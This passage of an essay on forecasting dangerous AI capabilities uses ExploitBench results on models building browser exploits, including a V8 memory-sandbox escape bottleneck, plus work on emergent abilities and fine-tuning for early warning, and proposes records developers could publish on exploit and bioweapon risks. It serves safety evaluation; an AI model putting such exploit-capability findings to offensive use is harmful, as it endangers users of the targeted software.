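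| Reliability per step | Success on the whole task | Expected successes in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 0.6 |
| 90% | 35% | 7 |
| 97% | 74% | 15 |

An evaluator who tests only the whole task will probably see no successes when each step is 70% reliable and several when each step is 90% reliable. The increase makes each step only 1.3 times as reliable, but it makes the whole task twelve times as likely to succeed. An evaluator who had tested the steps separately would have anticipated the improvement.

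Success on a whole task can jump even when no step gets easier. If a model that completes each step 70% of the time learns to notice a failed step and retry it once, its success rate rises to 91% per step, and from 2.8% to 39% on a ten-step task. Noticing mistakes is useful in almost any work, so the model could learn it from harmless tasks.

On ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for 16 stages of an attack, the average score less than doubled from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, while the number of complete exploits rose about fiftyfold. Counting distinct flaws instead of successful attempts gives a similar pattern. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51 stages and completed exploits for two of the 41 flaws, while Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 and completed exploits for 21.

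Multiplying equal steps explains only part of the difference between the two Opus models. If the stages came in a fixed order and were equally hard, the average number reached would be

*p* + *p*² + … + *p*¹⁶

If every stage were equally hard, Opus 4.8's average of 5.56 would require a reliability of about 86% per stage, and Opus 5's average of 10.14 would require about 94%. At those rates, Opus 4.8 should have completed about 9% of its exploits and Opus 5 about 40%, a rise of four or five times. They actually completed 0.5% and 24%, a rise of about fifty times. The stages therefore can't have been equally hard, and Opus 4.8 must have failed at one or more late stages almost every time.

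*ExploitBench* (2026), which introduced the benchmark in May, identified such an obstacle. It concluded that public models could not reliably produce the building blocks for escaping a protected area of memory in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The paper predicted that public models would close this gap, because Mythos Preview had shown it was possible within the test's limits. Opus 5 largely closed it two months later.

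A forecaster should therefore watch the least reliable component more closely than the average reliability of all the components. This still requires a correct list of components, and even that doesn't guarantee a correct forecast. Some of Qu's models could perform every step but never the whole task, and others failed a test of a skill that they seemed to use successfully in longer solutions.

### Is the jump only in the measure?

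Researchers had a similar dispute about earlier language models. In 2022, Jason Wei and his colleagues called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, scores on arithmetic with large numbers stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many such jumps come from how researchers score answers. If an answer counts only when every digit is right, the score behaves like success on the ten-step task. When they scored models' arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct string of digits, the improvement was gradual. Wei's group had already warned that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual gains. Wei also argued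 that such scoring is often appropriate, because someone who asks for a sum wants the right answer, not a nearly right one.

Gradual measures are better for forecasting dangerous capabilities, but all-or-nothing measures are better for describing the harm. If a success rate is *p*¹⁰, its logarithm is 10 log *p*, so plotting the logarithm removes much of the apparent jump. The harm can still be sudden, because an attacker who gets through ten of sixteen stages may gain little, while one who completes all sixteen can run any code they like in the targeted program. Schaeffer and colleagues could also choose their measure after seeing the results, whereas a forecaster has to choose one beforehand.

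In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that, unlike a thermometer, no measure of AI ability has units of equal size. We can often say which of two models is better, but not by how much. Lewis also points out that for some tasks, such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success at all would be transformative, and improving the success rate would matter much less. Whether progress is smooth or sudden therefore depends on the scale someone has chosen.

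Forecasters can avoid much of this difficulty by predicting when a model will first pass a fixed threshold, such as producing working exploits for at least 10% of a set of new flaws at a cost of less than $1,000 each. That date does not depend on how anyone draws the curve.

### Testing weaker models for later abilities

Fine-tuning today's models can also give early warning. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues fine-tuned models that did no better than chance at a task when only prompted. Fine-tuning made the ability appear in weaker models than prompting alone did, and more training examples made it appear in weaker models still. They measured how this threshold moved with the number of examples and used the trend to estimate how strong a model would need to be to do the task without fine-tuning. In some cases the method worked for models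 trained with up to four times as much computation as the ones they fine-tuned.

In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, estimates that a fourfold gain in effective computation equals about half a year of progress. By that estimate, the method might give about six months' warning, or less if progress has since sped up. For dangerous abilities, evaluators would also have to train a model on the dangerous task and keep that model secure.

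A forecaster also needs to predict what RL will add. Qu cites 2025 research by Kang and colleagues in which models that scored higher after fine-tuning sometimes ended up worse after RL. Success over many attempts and prediction loss on new examples predicted the final result better. Qu also cites a 2025 study in which Gandhi and colleagues found that models improved more under RL if they already checked their work, abandoned failing approaches, set intermediate goals and worked backwards from the desired result. A developer could test for these habits without using any dangerous material.

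Developers can also test RL before pretraining is finished. Qu reports that Bansal and colleagues (2026) applied RL to partly pretrained models and substantially improved their reasoning, even fairly early in pretraining. A short trial might reveal a dangerous ability while the developer could still change the rest of the training. If the trial revealed no such ability, the model might still gain the missing component by the end of pretraining.

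### Why by-products may jump

The best forecasting method may depend on whether a developer is trying to produce the ability. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, gave a reason for this in 2018. In a passage that *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes, he wrote that evolution changes continuously on the measure it optimises but "can change extremely rapidly on other metrics". He was answering people who expected AI to advance abruptly because humans had overtaken other apes quickly by evolutionary standards. He argued that evolution had not selected for technology or power over other species. He expected AI's usefulness to grow smoothly because developers optimise for it.

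This is reassuring about AI progress as a whole but less so about dangerous capabilities. When a developer avoids hacking tasks, any hacking ability the model gains is a by-product of its other training. If Christiano is right, leaving those tasks out may make the ability weaker at any given time but also harder to predict. The jump from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 fits this argument but isn't strong evidence for it, because nobody has published results for a comparable series of models deliberately and steadily trained to hack.

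In a discussion titled *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, a commenter thought it likely that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, but that evolution missed them because it favours only what brings an immediate advantage. The commenter asked whether AI developers would miss such changes too. Developers can plan ahead, but if they also overlook a simple and powerful improvement, even an ability they are aiming for could improve suddenly when somebody finds it.

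Christiano also argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that somebody will usually build a slightly worse version of a system before anyone builds the real thing. This applies to by-products too. Older models gained partial control of Firefox increasingly often before any model could regularly finish the attack. The components a by-product shares with ordinary work may therefore give much more warning than its other components.

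### Are better environments already part of the trend?

If poor training environments have been holding AI back, as Ngo thought they eventually would, a sudden improvement in them might make progress faster than any extrapolation predicts. In September 2025 some people expected this, arguing that companies had scaled up RL on badly made tasks and that progress would leap ahead once they obtained good ones.

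Greenblatt disagreed, arguing that better environments had already driven a substantial part of progress in late 2024 and 2025. He saw the trend as the sum of many advances that each look like a breakthrough to the people working on them, and without which progress would have slowed. He counted perhaps two advances in about twenty years that had clearly broken the trend: deep learning at scale and, less certainly, large-scale pretraining on text. He also showed that companies could afford to improve their environments a lot, since a billion dollars would buy 100,000 environments at $10,000 each, or ten million at $100.

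The best evidence for a break is that growth has kept speeding up. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time of METR's horizons at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The latest figure is about 110 days (3.6 months). In September 2025 Greenblatt calculated that if the trend continued, it would take three years for models to succeed at half of self-contained, month-long tasks. If a working month is 167 hours, going from 27 hours to a month takes about 2.6 doublings. At the current rate, models would get there around September 2027, a year earlier than he calculated.

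A second reason to expect a break is that AI systems now help build AI systems. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research. In 2025, Greenblatt recognised that models building their own training environments could speed up progress, but he expected the effect to be gradual.

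There is also reason to expect a slowdown, because companies can increase RL spending very quickly only while it is a small share of their computation. For that reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November results do not yet show a slowdown.

Even if Greenblatt is right about progress overall, his argument doesn't cover individual abilities. A company could move a tenth of its budget for training environments from office work to computer security. Its average progress might hardly change, but its next model could be far ahead of the trend at hacking. A forecaster looking at general benchmarks would not see the reason, so a list of training tasks is most useful in cases like this.

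### What a developer could record and publish

Four records for each danger would let forecasters use all three methods. The table suggests what they might contain.

| Record | Software exploits | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant knowledge in the data | Writing about attacks, what filters removed and the date of the newest text | Specialist papers, what filters removed and how much they probably missed |
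| Component skills | Success rate at each step and at combining steps | Success at harmless stand-ins for planning, troubleshooting and interpreting experiments |
| Targeted practice | Exploit tasks, security repairs and text written by models that already hack well | Training on laboratory protocols and on designing biological sequences |
| Tools available in use | Code execution, debuggers, network access and number of attempts | Search, specialised biological models and access to laboratory services |

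The records are most useful together. A model that has the knowledge and nearly all the components may need only a little practice to gain the full ability, and a user might be able to supply that practice by fine-tuning. A model that lacks essential facts is further from the full ability, unless it has a tool that can find them. The record of tools should also describe the software that runs the model, because *ExploitBench* found that changing this software affected some models' scores more than others.

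Current disclosures contain much less. Anthropic describes Opus 5's training data only in general terms and doesn't say how many of the programming tasks were security exercises, so outsiders can't tell whether the model had a little incidental practice at security work or none.

Developers have a reason to withhold such details. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on what Anthropic had removed. A developer could give the four records to an outside evaluator on similar terms. If the developer also provided a forecast for each danger before training began, listing the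 components and thresholds, the evaluator could later publish which forecasts had been right without revealing the training data.
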